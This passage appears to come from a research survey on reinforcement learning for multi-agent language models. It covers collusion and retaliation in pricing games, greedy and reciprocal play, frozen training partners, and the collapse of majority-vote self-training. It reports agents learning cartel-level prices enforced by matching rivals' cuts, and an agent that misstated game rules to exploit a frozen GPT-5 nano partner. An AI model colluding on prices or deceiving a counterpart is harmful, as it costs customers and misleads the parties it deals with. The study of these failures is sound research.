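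The reward that Li and colleagues combine with their estimator could encourage collusion if agents were trained on the sum of their returns. Two agents each answer a problem, criticise the other's answer and then revise their own. An agent's return is the score of its revised answer plus a multiple of the improvement in its partner's score between first answer and revision. An agent that gives a deliberately poor first answer and then corrects it therefore raises its partner's return but not its own. If a designer summed the two returns to encourage teamwork, poor first answers would raise the total, and training could reinforce them in both agents. Li and colleagues do not report such behaviour, and the possibility follows only from the formula.

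The published designs fit into the scheme as follows.

| Method | Reward | Comparison | Division by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-GRPO, Zhao and colleagues | Team reward plus local reward | Same role, same turn, same history | Yes, written as a general normalising function |
| MAGRPO, Liu and colleagues | One joint return | Whole rollouts | No |
| Dr. MAS, Feng and colleagues | One outcome for the team | Same role, over the steps at which it acts | Yes, separately for each agent |
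| MARSHAL, Yuan and colleagues | Each player's game return | Same player position | No |
| *Tempo-Zero* | Separate for each role | Same role | No |
| Robust estimator, Li and colleagues | Own revised answer plus partner's improvement | Batch of returns, with a robust centre | Yes |

None of these methods compares co-players only with one another inside a single rollout, so the passivity and the rewards for harming outsiders calculated above remain predictions for language models. A system could still make that comparison by accident, for instance if its code groups samples by episode number. When agents have individual rewards, a reviewer can check for this by taking one recorded batch, raising a single co-player's reward in one rollout by 1, and recomputing another agent's advantage in the same rollout before dividing by the standard deviation. With four agents and eight rollouts, same-role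 comparison leaves that advantage unchanged, pooled comparison lowers it by about 0.03, and within-rollout comparison lowers it by 0.25.

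## Choosing separate or shared rewards, and the partners to train against

The calculations for the prisoner's dilemma predict that separate rewards push agents towards defection and that a summed reward pushes them towards cooperation. Experiments with small models mostly match these predictions, although the cooperative habits that language models learn from human text and feedback could have made them behave differently in training. The experiments also show that the same reward can produce very different behaviour depending on the partner an agent trains against.

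### Separate rewards in three games

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The researchers called the actions A and B and did not name the game, since the models had probably read about it.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each proposes how many of each item to keep, and if the proposals exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the proposals. Trust-and-Split works the same way with ten coins, but each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the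 other. Each player can send one message before proposing, and both see the hands and proposals afterwards.

Both players were copies of one model, and each player's actions earned credit only for that player's own rewards. The trainer played groups of $k$ games with the same random seed, so the item values or hands were identical across a group. It then compared a player's return in game $i$ with the mean return in the other games at the same round:

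$$A_t^{(i)} = G_t^{(i)} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} G_t^{(j)}$$

Here $G_t^{(i)}$ is the discounted sum of the player's rewards from round $t$ to the end. The shared seed removes the luck of the deal from the comparison, and leaving out game $i$'s own return avoids the small rescaling in ordinary GRPO.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in the three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with a higher reward than mutual defection gives and drifted down to that level. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while and then collapsed into it, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. The agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still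 asked for all the coins.

In Trust-and-Split, an agent gains little this way. In a fully cooperative round, the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins and scores 100, while the other scores 0. If the player with the losing hand also asks for ten coins, each gets five. With separate rewards, the greedy player's reward includes the 5 points it gains but not the 50 its partner loses. Two greedy players each average 27.5 points a round, compared with 50 if they cooperate.

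Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the length of the game random, so the fixed length of ten rounds does not seem to cause the greedy play. A fixed length could have mattered because nobody can punish a defection in the last round, which can give agents a reason to defect in earlier rounds too. For a designer who wants high joint reward, greedy play is a degenerate equilibrium, but it is not collusion, since both agents end up worse off than they could be and neither enforces anything.

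### Summed rewards and outside partners

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with the same algorithm on the sum of both players' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, these agents reached the highest possible reward when playing copies of themselves, but greedy agents trained on separate rewards easily exploited them. Under the game's rules, a player that always asks for ten coins against a fully cooperative partner averages 52.5 points a round, while the partner averages 25.

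Training the cooperative agents against greedy partners would probably not have fixed this. When a cooperative agent has the losing hand against a greedy partner, their combined score is 100 points if it asks for nothing and 55 if it asks for ten coins. A summed reward therefore favours conceding to any partner, including one that never concedes in return.

A shared reward suits agents that will only work with each other, such as a coder and a tester on one team. It is riskier for agents that will negotiate with other people's systems, and a poor choice for agents that should compete. Two sellers' combined profit is highest at the monopoly price, so training them on that sum would reward them for pricing like a cartel, without either needing to punish the other for undercutting.

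### Rewarding reciprocity with Advantage Alignment

An agent can avoid both problems if it cooperates only with partners that cooperate too. To train such agents, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an existing method from a family known as opponent shaping. These methods take account of how an agent's behaviour influences what its partner will do. For player 1's action in round $t$, the method replaces the ordinary advantage $A_t^1$ with

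$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1,$$

where $A_t^2$ is player 2's advantage in the same round, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. The sum records how well player 1 has done in earlier rounds. If it is positive, training reinforces actions that help player 2, and if it is negative, training reinforces actions that hurt player 2.

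The settings for the prisoner's dilemma are $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose player 1's only earlier advantage was −2, in the previous round, and it now takes an action with an advantage of −0.5 for itself and −2 for its partner. Ordinary training would discourage that action. The added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) × 0.9 × (−2), or +1.62, so the total is +1.12 and training reinforces the retaliation. If player 1's earlier advantage had been +2, the total would have been −2.12.

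In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played tit-for-tat, repeating their partner's last move. Against a partner that always defects, they lost only the first round. In Split No-Comm, they reached about 86% of the full-cooperation reward. One defection by the partner in that game could make them defect for the rest of it. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent answered a greedy proposal with one of its own in the next round and went back to cooperating after its partner did.

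Training reached high joint reward in six of eight runs with different random seeds. Piche and colleagues then froze those six agents and trained new GRPO agents against them on separate rewards. The new agents learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer earned them more reward. The test left out the two failed runs, so it measures the method's robustness only when training succeeds.

Nobody outside the pair loses when the two players cooperate, so this reciprocity is not collusion. However, the same update could teach two sellers to keep prices high and punish undercutting. This is only an inference from the form of the update, because Piche and colleagues did not train agents in a market.

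### Three training partners in one pricing game

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained agents in a market and varied the partner. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each sets a price in every period. In the single-period Nash equilibrium, both charge 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925.

Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. Each training step sampled four groups of eight sessions, and each session lasted 16 periods. GRPO credited each price with the discounted profit from that period onwards, minus the group's mean for the same period. Before training, the model typically charged 8.60, ignored its rival and earned 13% of the profit at the Nash price.

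In self-play, the agent learned to charge its cost plus 0.50 almost every time, which is close to the Nash price. When Tran and Yu forced one copy to cut its price by 10%, the other did not react. The agent had learned a fixed markup, and it still added 0.50 when they multiplied all costs and prices by ten. The Nash markup was now 4.73, and the agent's profit fell to about a tenth of the Nash profit.

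They also trained agents against a scripted tit-for-tat rival, which starts at the monopoly price and then repeats the agent's last price. Undercutting this rival wins customers for one period and brings a matching cut in the next. The agent learned to keep its price at about the monopoly level. Two copies of the trained agent both charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned 1.5 times the Nash profit. The agent had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish a rival, so neither copy reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, and the cut was profitable. All three seeds gave this result, but the larger Qwen3-1.7B did not reproduce it. Its copies kept lowering their prices slightly until they were below the Nash level.

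The last partner was a scripted cheater that charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10–25% in about half the periods. It stopped cheating only if the agent answered a cut with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the partner's price. The cheating then stopped for ten periods. The agent didn't learn to start this price war in any of the nine seeds. It learned to copy the partner's last price, which is tit-for-tat in prices.

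Copies of these agents also charged 2.00 in seven of the nine seeds, but here, when one copy cut its price by 10%, the other matched the cut in full. In four of those seeds the cut then lost money, so the pair was enforcing its high price. In the other three the cut was still profitable. In the remaining two seeds, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below.

| Training partner | Rule learned | Price when two copies meet | Reply to a 10% cut | Seeds that enforce |
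|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Cost plus 0.50 | About 1.50 | None | 0 of 1 |
| Scripted tit-for-tat | Keep the price high | 2.00 | None | 0 of 3 |
| Scripted cheater | Copy the rival's last price | 2.00 in seven of nine seeds | Full match in those seven | 4 of 9 |

The four enforcing seeds are the most direct evidence of strict collusion learned under group-relative training, but that evidence is weak. Tran and Yu put the 95% interval for the true share of enforcing seeds at 14% to 79%, and two of the four price cuts reduced profit only slightly. Since the pair charges more than the monopoly price, cuts of up to 5% raised profit even when the other copy matched them, while cuts of 20% reduced it. When Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B were trained against the same cheater, three of nine pairs enforced a high price. When the scripted rival cheated in 80% of periods, the agent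 charged about the Nash price instead of a high one.

A customer would pay 2.00 whether a pair of agents enforces its price or ignores every price cut, but the difference matters for the remedy. A single competitor that undercuts the market would profit against agents that never respond, but might not profit against agents that match its cuts.

### How far ahead the credit reaches

All of these results used a discount factor of 0.9. The discount factor sets the credit horizon, which is how much of the future counts when training judges an action. If $r_t$ is the agent's profit in period $t$, the return that GRPO compares across the group is

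$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, an action is credited only with the current period's profit. The rival responds one period later, so its response does not affect the credit for the action that provoked it.

From a price of 2.00, a 10% cut earns the agent an extra 0.395 of a period's Nash profit. If the agent returns to 2.00 in the next period while its rival copies the cut, the agent loses 0.434. With $\gamma = 0$, the cut is credited with +0.395. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the credit over the two periods is 0.395 − 0.9 × 0.434, or about +0.004, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ it is about −0.017. Retaliation can therefore deter an agent only if the credit horizon includes the period in which the rival retaliates.

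The training runs match this calculation. With $\gamma = 0$, agents undercut the tit-for-tat rival until they reached the Nash price, and they settled at about the same price against the cheater. AT-GRPO, described earlier, has a similarly short horizon.

A short credit horizon might therefore help prevent strict collusion, but it suits poorly the many tasks in which an agent must take steps that are rewarded later. The evidence that it helps is also hard to interpret. The short-sighted agents undercut their rival so early that it almost never cheated, so they had little chance to learn to match a cut. When Tran and Yu placed two copies at 2.00 and forced a 10% cut, the short-sighted Qwen agent followed by only 11% of the cut. A short-sighted Llama agent followed by 44%, slightly more than simple profit maximisation would explain. A short horizon removes the reward for deterring a rival,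 but an agent may still copy prices out of habit.

A long horizon also doesn't produce punishment by itself. Plain GRPO still led to greedy play when Piche and colleagues used discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96. In Tran and Yu's self-play runs, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0$ led to nearly the same markup.

### Why the agents did not learn the price war

A price war was the best response to the cheater. Each war cost an agent 27% of one period's Nash profit, but holding the monopoly price and fighting a war after every cheat would have earned 5% more over a session than matching the cuts. Tran and Yu's calculations suggest that the delay between the cost and the benefit doesn't explain why the agents failed to learn this. Early in a session, a response that started a war would have received a return about one period's Nash profit higher than one in the same group that matched the cut, so GRPO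 would have reinforced it strongly.

The agents almost never answered a cheat with a war. In each of the nine seeds, they sampled one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers. At a rate of 0.03%, about one in 400 groups of eight would contain a war, and the agent could learn nothing about war from the other groups.

Matching a rival's price cut was easier to discover than starting a price war, because the rival's last price appears in the prompt and the price needed for a war does not. The untrained Qwen3-0.6B rarely did either, because it charged far more than its rival. As training brought its price down to the rival's level, it often answered by copying a number from the prompt. This was rewarded immediately, because the cheating rival returned to the monopoly price in the next period.

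Larger models did not explore better in this respect. Four untrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters started a war only twice in 31,543 answers. Switching to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) did not help either. PPO estimates a baseline with a learned value function, so it still gets a signal when all answers agree, but the agents still learned to match.

To check the explanation, Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a war and updated the model as if it had chosen that answer. All four Qwen3-0.6B seeds learned to use war in 30–58% of their own answers to a cheat. Replacing three answers in a hundred was also enough to teach it. When the researchers left the forced wars out of the update, the agent did not learn it.

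The agents often learned to fight price cuts only in circumstances like those in training. Agents from two seeds fought mainly after a cut from the monopoly price, where the scripted cheater had operated. An agent from another seed fought only early in a session, because the prompt gave the period number and training sessions had lasted just 16 periods. Only one of the four seeds produced an agent that fought a price war over a 10% cut from the price where its own copies settled.

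The data an agent learns from can therefore matter as much as the reward. If demonstrations or inserted examples contain retaliation, GRPO may reinforce a strategy that the model would rarely have tried on its own. Tran and Yu tested this only with forced prices, so it is not known whether ordinary demonstrations would have the same effect.

### The case for a frozen partner

To keep agents from adapting to each other, a designer can train one at a time against a partner whose weights do not change. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for a bargaining task in which a buyer and a seller, each with a private limit price for an item, exchange offers and messages. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on recorded negotiations, then trained them against a fixed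 GPT-4.1 using GRPO with a group size of eight.

Bergemann and colleagues give three reasons for using a fixed opponent. Its behaviour does not drift, so a change in reward is easier to trace to the agent's own actions. The agent and opponent cannot adapt to each other and settle into a degenerate equilibrium. The opponent also bargains well enough for the agent to learn from it. Bergemann and colleagues did not run a self-play version for comparison, so these are reasons for the design rather than findings.

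An agent can overfit to a frozen partner by learning strategies that work against that partner but fail against others. Bergemann and colleagues checked for this with o3-mini, a model the agents had not met in training, using scenarios in which the seller's minimum exceeded the buyer's maximum, so the rational outcome was no deal. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter seller made a deal in 4% of these scenarios. Fine-tuning on recorded negotiations lowered the rate to 0.5% or less against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. After GRPO, it was 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini.

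This is weak evidence of overfitting, because the difference is only 10 scenarios out of 400, which chance could explain, and the 14-billion-parameter seller stayed at 0.25% or below throughout. The reward explains more of the result. It left out part of the task, and a frozen partner does not make up for that. The agent got zero for utility both when it sensibly walked away and when it accepted a loss. In a scenario without a profitable deal, a group containing both outcomes would have equal utility rewards, so that part of the reward could not teach the agent to refuse. When a profitable deal was possible, closing a deal usually earned more than leaving without one. GRPO also undid most of the gain in bargaining strength from fine-tuning. Against GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus rose from 22.4% to 40.8% with fine-tuning, then fell to 20.4% after GRPO. The pattern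 was the same against o3-mini.

A fixed partner also gives the agent being trained time to find the partner's weaknesses. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-5 nano in Trust-and-Split. The agent did badly at first, but after about 150 steps its reward rose while GPT-5 nano's fell. The agent sometimes misstated which hand beats which and asked for the coins, and GPT-5 nano accepted. They did only one run because of the cost of calling GPT-5 nano, so the result shows that an agent can learn such exploitation, but not how often it would.

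Freezing the partner during training does not rule out collusion later, either. The agents that enforced high prices in Tran and Yu's experiments had all trained against a scripted rival. They learned to match its price cuts because doing so earned more against a rival that cheated. When two copies competed with each other, the same habit enforced high prices. Competing firms that used the same trained model would create this situation without intending to.

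### The case for a pool of past partners

A middle option between self-play and a single frozen partner is to save earlier versions of the agent and draw some of its partners from that pool. Piche and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's parameters, so saving many versions took little storage. The agent played half its games against an earlier version and half against the current one. The researchers wanted diverse partners because agents that meet only their current selves can get stuck in mutual defection.

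The pool made no noticeable difference to plain GRPO with either separate or summed rewards, so Piche and colleagues left it out of those runs to save computation and used it only for Advantage Alignment.

This is probably because defecting in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma earns more reward than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If no earlier version punishes defection later in the game, defecting also earns more against any mixture of them. With summed rewards, giving way is best against every earlier version. A pool can change what the agent learns only if some of its members respond in a way that changes which action earns the most. The frozen Advantage Alignment agents responded this way, and agents trained against them with plain GRPO learned to cooperate.

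It may therefore be better to choose a pool's members for how they behave than to fill it with checkpoints saved at regular intervals. For a negotiation task, a designer might include partners that reciprocate, partners that take everything they can, and models from other developers. Bergemann and colleagues also recommend more diverse training opponents. Such a pool costs more to build and run, and the agent's reward becomes noisier because it depends on which partner the agent meets. Designers need to be particularly careful when training agents that set prices, because a pool with many rivals that cheat and then return to high prices could teach the agents to match price cuts, the same behavior that Tran and Yu observed.

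### Does self-play breed collusion?

The results for plain GRPO with separate rewards do not support the reasonable fear that copies of one model, because they share habits, will learn to collude when trained together. Piche and colleagues saw greedy play in three games and three model families. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, self-play led Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B to prices close to the Nash level, and none of them learned to punish. A copy does not regularly undercut, so the agent has few chances to learn to respond to undercutting.

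Self-play also failed to strengthen existing collusion. Tran and Yu trained one of the agents that enforced their prices for another 50 steps against itself. The copies kept charging 2.00, but all eight sessions in every group had the same outcome, so the reward gave no training signal. The response to a price cut became shorter, and a 10% cut, which had previously lost money, became slightly profitable.

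In a trading game, two copies of Qwen3-0.6B trained in self-play learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's value, which was stated in the prompt. They earned about 1.15 times the Nash profit, roughly what a cartel would earn. This looked like collusion, but a single trader without a rival learned the same rule, as did agents trained with $\gamma = 0$. In a market with less background trading, the rule was far more competitive than Nash play.

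Other training choices can still produce cooperation in self-play, where a model trains with copies of itself. A summed reward led to complete cooperation, and Advantage Alignment led to cooperation backed by punishment. A designer who fears collusion therefore has reason to examine the reward and the update rule before giving up self-play.

The strongest reason for caution is that older pricing programs, Q-learning agents that Tran and Yu trained against each other in the same game, did learn to punish price cuts, as they had in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues. When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much, and the first cut lost money. Q-learners try every price many times over millions of periods, while the language models trained for about 100,000 periods and mostly repeated what they already did. Self-play between language models might therefore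 end differently with much longer training or wider exploration.

The games were also far simpler than most real tasks. They had two players, a few actions per round and rewards computed by a formula, and the models that Tran and Yu trained had at most 4 billion parameters. Many of the self-play results come from a single run per setting. A larger model may behave differently even before training. GPT-5.2, which Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, already matched forced 10% price cuts in full. Neither group of researchers trained a model that already punished at the start of training, so their results do not show whether self-play would preserve that behaviour or remove it.

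## Rewarding agents for agreeing with one another

Many questions have no answer key, and writing one is expensive. Some developers therefore give each sample in a group a higher reward for matching the others. This reward can raise a model's accuracy for hundreds of training steps, but it can also lead every sample to the same wrong answer.

### A group that serves as its own answer key

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applied the simplest version to unlabelled test questions. The trainer samples several answers to a question and finds the most common one. Every sample that matches it earns 1, and the rest earn 0. In a graded version, a sample earns the share of its group that gave the same answer, counting itself:

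$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of samples with the same answer as sample } i}{n}$$

Suppose 10 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer to a question and the other 6 give the correct one. Each wrong sample receives a reward of 10/16, or 0.625, and each correct one receives 6/16, or 0.375. The mean reward is 0.531 and the standard deviation is 0.121, so the normalised advantages are about +0.77 for the wrong answer and −1.29 for the correct one, and training reinforces the wrong answer.

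The 0-or-1 reward gives exactly the same advantages in this example, because with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The two rewards can give different advantages when a group is more divided. If seven samples give one answer, six give another and the other three each give a unique answer, the six get an advantage of −0.88 under the 0-or-1 reward but +0.23 under the graded one. The graded reward can therefore preserve a common minority answer for a while.

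Under the 0-or-1 reward, each sample in a majority with share $v$ of the group gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$, and the rest get $-\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$ each. The smallest majorities therefore get the largest boost per sample. If 4 of 16 samples agree and the other 12 all differ, the four get +1.73 each, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that GRPO can quickly reinforce a wrong answer this way. If 15 of 16 agree, they get only +0.26 each, while the lone dissenter gets −3.87. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in majority-vote training to this penalty on each dissenter, which grows with the majority. But the total penalty falls from about 7.7 with six dissenters to 3.9 with one, because there are fewer dissenters to penalise.

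Under the graded reward, an answer that the model gives with probability $p$ earns $1/n + (1 - 1/n)p$ on average, so a more probable answer earns more on average whether or not it is true. Larger groups make the vote more likely to select the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is generally impossible to identify or correct such an error without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the reward is least reliable on the hardest questions, which are also the ones people have the most trouble labeling.

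### How a wrong answer locks in

Once all 16 samples agree, each earns a reward of 1, so the rewards have no variance and the question no longer contributes a gradient. If the agreed answer is wrong, the model has reached a degenerate equilibrium on that question.

A group of 16 wrong answers produces no gradient under a grounded reward either, but the two rewards differ when the model samples the correct answer again. A single correct sample among 15 wrong ones gets an advantage of +3.87 with a grounded reward and −3.87 with an agreement reward. If the model still gives the correct answer 1% of the time, that answer appears in about 15% of groups, and training with the agreement reward makes it less likely almost every time. In the pricing experiments, the agents failed to learn price wars because they hardly ever tried one. More exploration would not help here, because the agreement reward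 penalizes the better answer whenever it is in the minority.

A locked answer can still change, because many trainers penalize drift from the original model and because updates from other questions change the same weights.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that majority-vote training converges to the initial majority answer, assuming that the majority never changes and that its probability rises with every update. The first assumption can fail when two answers start close together. In the 16-sample example, if the model's true probability of a correct answer is 0.375, the correct answer still wins about one group in ten. A few such wins early in training can make the correct answer the most likely one. Chance can also make a wrong answer the most likely one on a question that the model had been getting right.

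Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often such upsets happen. Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between the two leading answers, measured in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. In the simplified case where each answer has its own independent logit, the runner-up wins with a probability of approximately

$$P\!\left(Y > \frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right),$$

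where $Y$ is a standard normal random variable, $\eta$ is the effective size of an update and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. If the fraction equals 1, the runner-up wins about 16% of the time. Cutting the update size to a quarter doubles the fraction and lowers the chance to about 2%. Smaller updates thus make the result follow the model's initial preference more closely, which helps only if that preference was correct.

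In a real network the answers share weights, so an update to one answer also affects the others. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling before training and used it to predict which answer would win on multiple-choice questions, for three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for another 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions. These answers were single letters, and the training had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so lock-in may be less permanent for long written solutions.

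Average accuracy can hide this process. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual mathematics problems through majority-vote training with GRPO. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of them, yet its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Much of the gain came from problems that the model could already solve sometimes and now solved more reliably. The strongest model, Qwen3-4B, got worse on only 0.8% of the MATH-500 problems.

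### Filtering the questions a model writes for itself

The risk grows when a model also writes the questions, since some of them may have no correct answer. In *Survive or Collapse* (May 2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues studied this case with Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained one set of weights as both a proposer, which wrote a short Python program and an input, and a solver, which predicted the output. GRPO updated both roles together, using groups of 16.

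The solver received either a grounded reward, which was 1 if its prediction matched the program's real output and 0 otherwise, or the graded agreement reward. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight fresh attempts, so harder tasks earned more. A grounded proposer had those attempts checked against the real output, while an ungrounded proposer had them checked against the output it had claimed when writing the task.

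A filter decided which tasks entered the training pool. When it was on, the system ran each program twice and admitted the task only if both runs succeeded and gave the same output. When it was off, the system admitted every task it could parse.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language of arithmetic expressions with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer, and the model had not seen the language before. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations on both tasks, omitting the one with an ungrounded proposer, a grounded solver and the filter on.

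| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
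| Ungrounded | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The agreement reward did almost as well on Python as the grounded reward when the filter was on, but all four runs without the filter ended far below the untrained model. The gains on expressions are less certain, because each score comes from 150 test items and has a sampling error of about 0.04.

To track the collapse, Pu and colleagues subtracted the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In both unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so nearly all samples agreed and nearly all were wrong. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since a program that crashes has no correct output to predict. But accuracy on held-out programs also fell, so the model had lost an ability it had before training.

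Pu and colleagues observed that once the samples had settled on a common answer, corrupted tasks earned higher agreement rewards than clean ones, because agreement was easiest to reach on tasks whose output was ambiguous. Corrupted tasks therefore did not lose influence through low rewards.

### Why the true answers did not save the solver

The unfiltered Python runs with a grounded solver also collapsed, even though the solver's reward came from running the program. The proposer had started to write programs whose output changes from run to run. For example, a Python program that turns a set of words into a list may order them differently each time it starts. The solver's reward then depends largely on luck, because it can predict a possible output and still earn 0 if the reference run produced a different one.

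In the expression language, where this cannot happen, the runs with a grounded solver and no filter stayed near the untrained model's accuracy, at 0.50 and 0.58. The runs with an agreement reward still fell to 0.38 and 0.18. Pu and colleagues conclude that ambiguous programs caused the grounded solver's collapse, and that the agreement reward can cause a collapse by itself. The comparison supports this, but the explanation for the grounded solver seems incomplete. A reward that depends only on luck should stop a model from learning, but it is less clear why it would drive accuracy from 0.14 to almost zero.

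### Why a better-informed proposer sped up the collapse

When the solver had an agreement reward and no filter, the collapse on Python came sooner with the grounded proposer than with the ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that a proposer checked against real outputs concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, for which the solver's samples easily converge on one answer. Because the solver's reward does not check that answer against the real output, the samples can converge on a wrong answer just as easily.

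The explanation is plausible but not well tested, because it rests on the training curves of two runs that differed only in the proposer's reward. Clean tasks alone cannot cause a collapse, since the filter also admits only clean tasks and the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with the filter on. In the expression language, the ungrounded proposer ended with the lower accuracy, 0.18 against 0.38, but that comparison covers the final result, not the speed. Designers should probably conclude only that checking the proposer against the truth does not make an unchecked solver safe.

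### How much leakage the filter can tolerate

Pu and colleagues then changed the filter so that it sometimes admitted tasks that failed its check. At a leak rate of 5%, each failing Python task has a 5% chance of entering the pool. The share of failing tasks in the pool can be higher or lower than 5%, depending on how many the proposer writes. Both roles were ungrounded in these runs.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while validation accuracy on Python output prediction fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage, but it was 0.004 at 40%. A broader validation score, averaged over several kinds of task, was 0.329 at 40% leakage, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and fell below that value only at 70%. A team that watched only the broader score would have missed the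 near-total failure at output prediction, the skill it was training.

Training may tolerate small leaks less well than these figures suggest. In a further run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy fell to 0.420 by step 450 and was 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.674 and 0.686 when the filter stayed strict throughout. The late leak did far more harm than the same leak from the beginning. Either the timing matters or results vary a lot between runs, so the exact thresholds in the sweep are uncertain.

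A strict filter can also leave the model with too few new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and learning stalled once the model had used up the old ones. Leakage did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

### Is filtering more important than the reward?

Pu and colleagues argue that a strict filter is sufficient for stable training whatever the reward, and that no reward is sufficient without the filter. In their experiments, the filtered runs stayed stable even with an agreement reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, incorrectly presents the result as showing that collapse is the default when either the filter or the grounding of the reward fails.

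The results support the claim for one model, on one kind of Python task, for up to 700 training steps, but not in the expression language, where every valid expression has a single answer anyway and the solver's reward determined whether runs held steady or collapsed.

Results from training on fixed sets of problems give a stronger reason for doubt. He and colleagues applied a majority-vote reward to Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, which have definite answers, so a filter for ambiguous tasks would have had little to remove. Accuracy at first rose as fast as with true rewards, then fell while the agreement reward kept rising. The researchers tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for drifting from the original model, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps. The longest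 run by Pu and colleagues was shorter than that. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had earlier seen a 7-billion-parameter model peak after 400 to 600 steps on the same problems and then get worse.

The filter also leaves the solver's incentive unchanged. Sixteen identical wrong predictions about a valid program still earn a reward of 1 each. Filtering seems to make training less likely to reach that outcome, at least within 700 steps, but it is still an equilibrium.

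The filter also has a practical problem, which is that it has to run a program to check it, and running the program produces the correct output. A designer who can run this filter can therefore use the grounded reward with almost no extra work. Agreement rewards are attractive for problems where nobody can compute the answer, and the filter can't be used on those problems.

Changing the update rule can help even without a filter. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the graded agreement reward but excluded the final answer's tokens from the update, so that only the reasoning before it was trained. Their runs did not collapse. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on true answers and 41.4% for the best majority-voting checkpoint. Masking the answer tokens blocks the most direct way to raise agreement,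 but a model could still learn reasoning that leads to a default answer.

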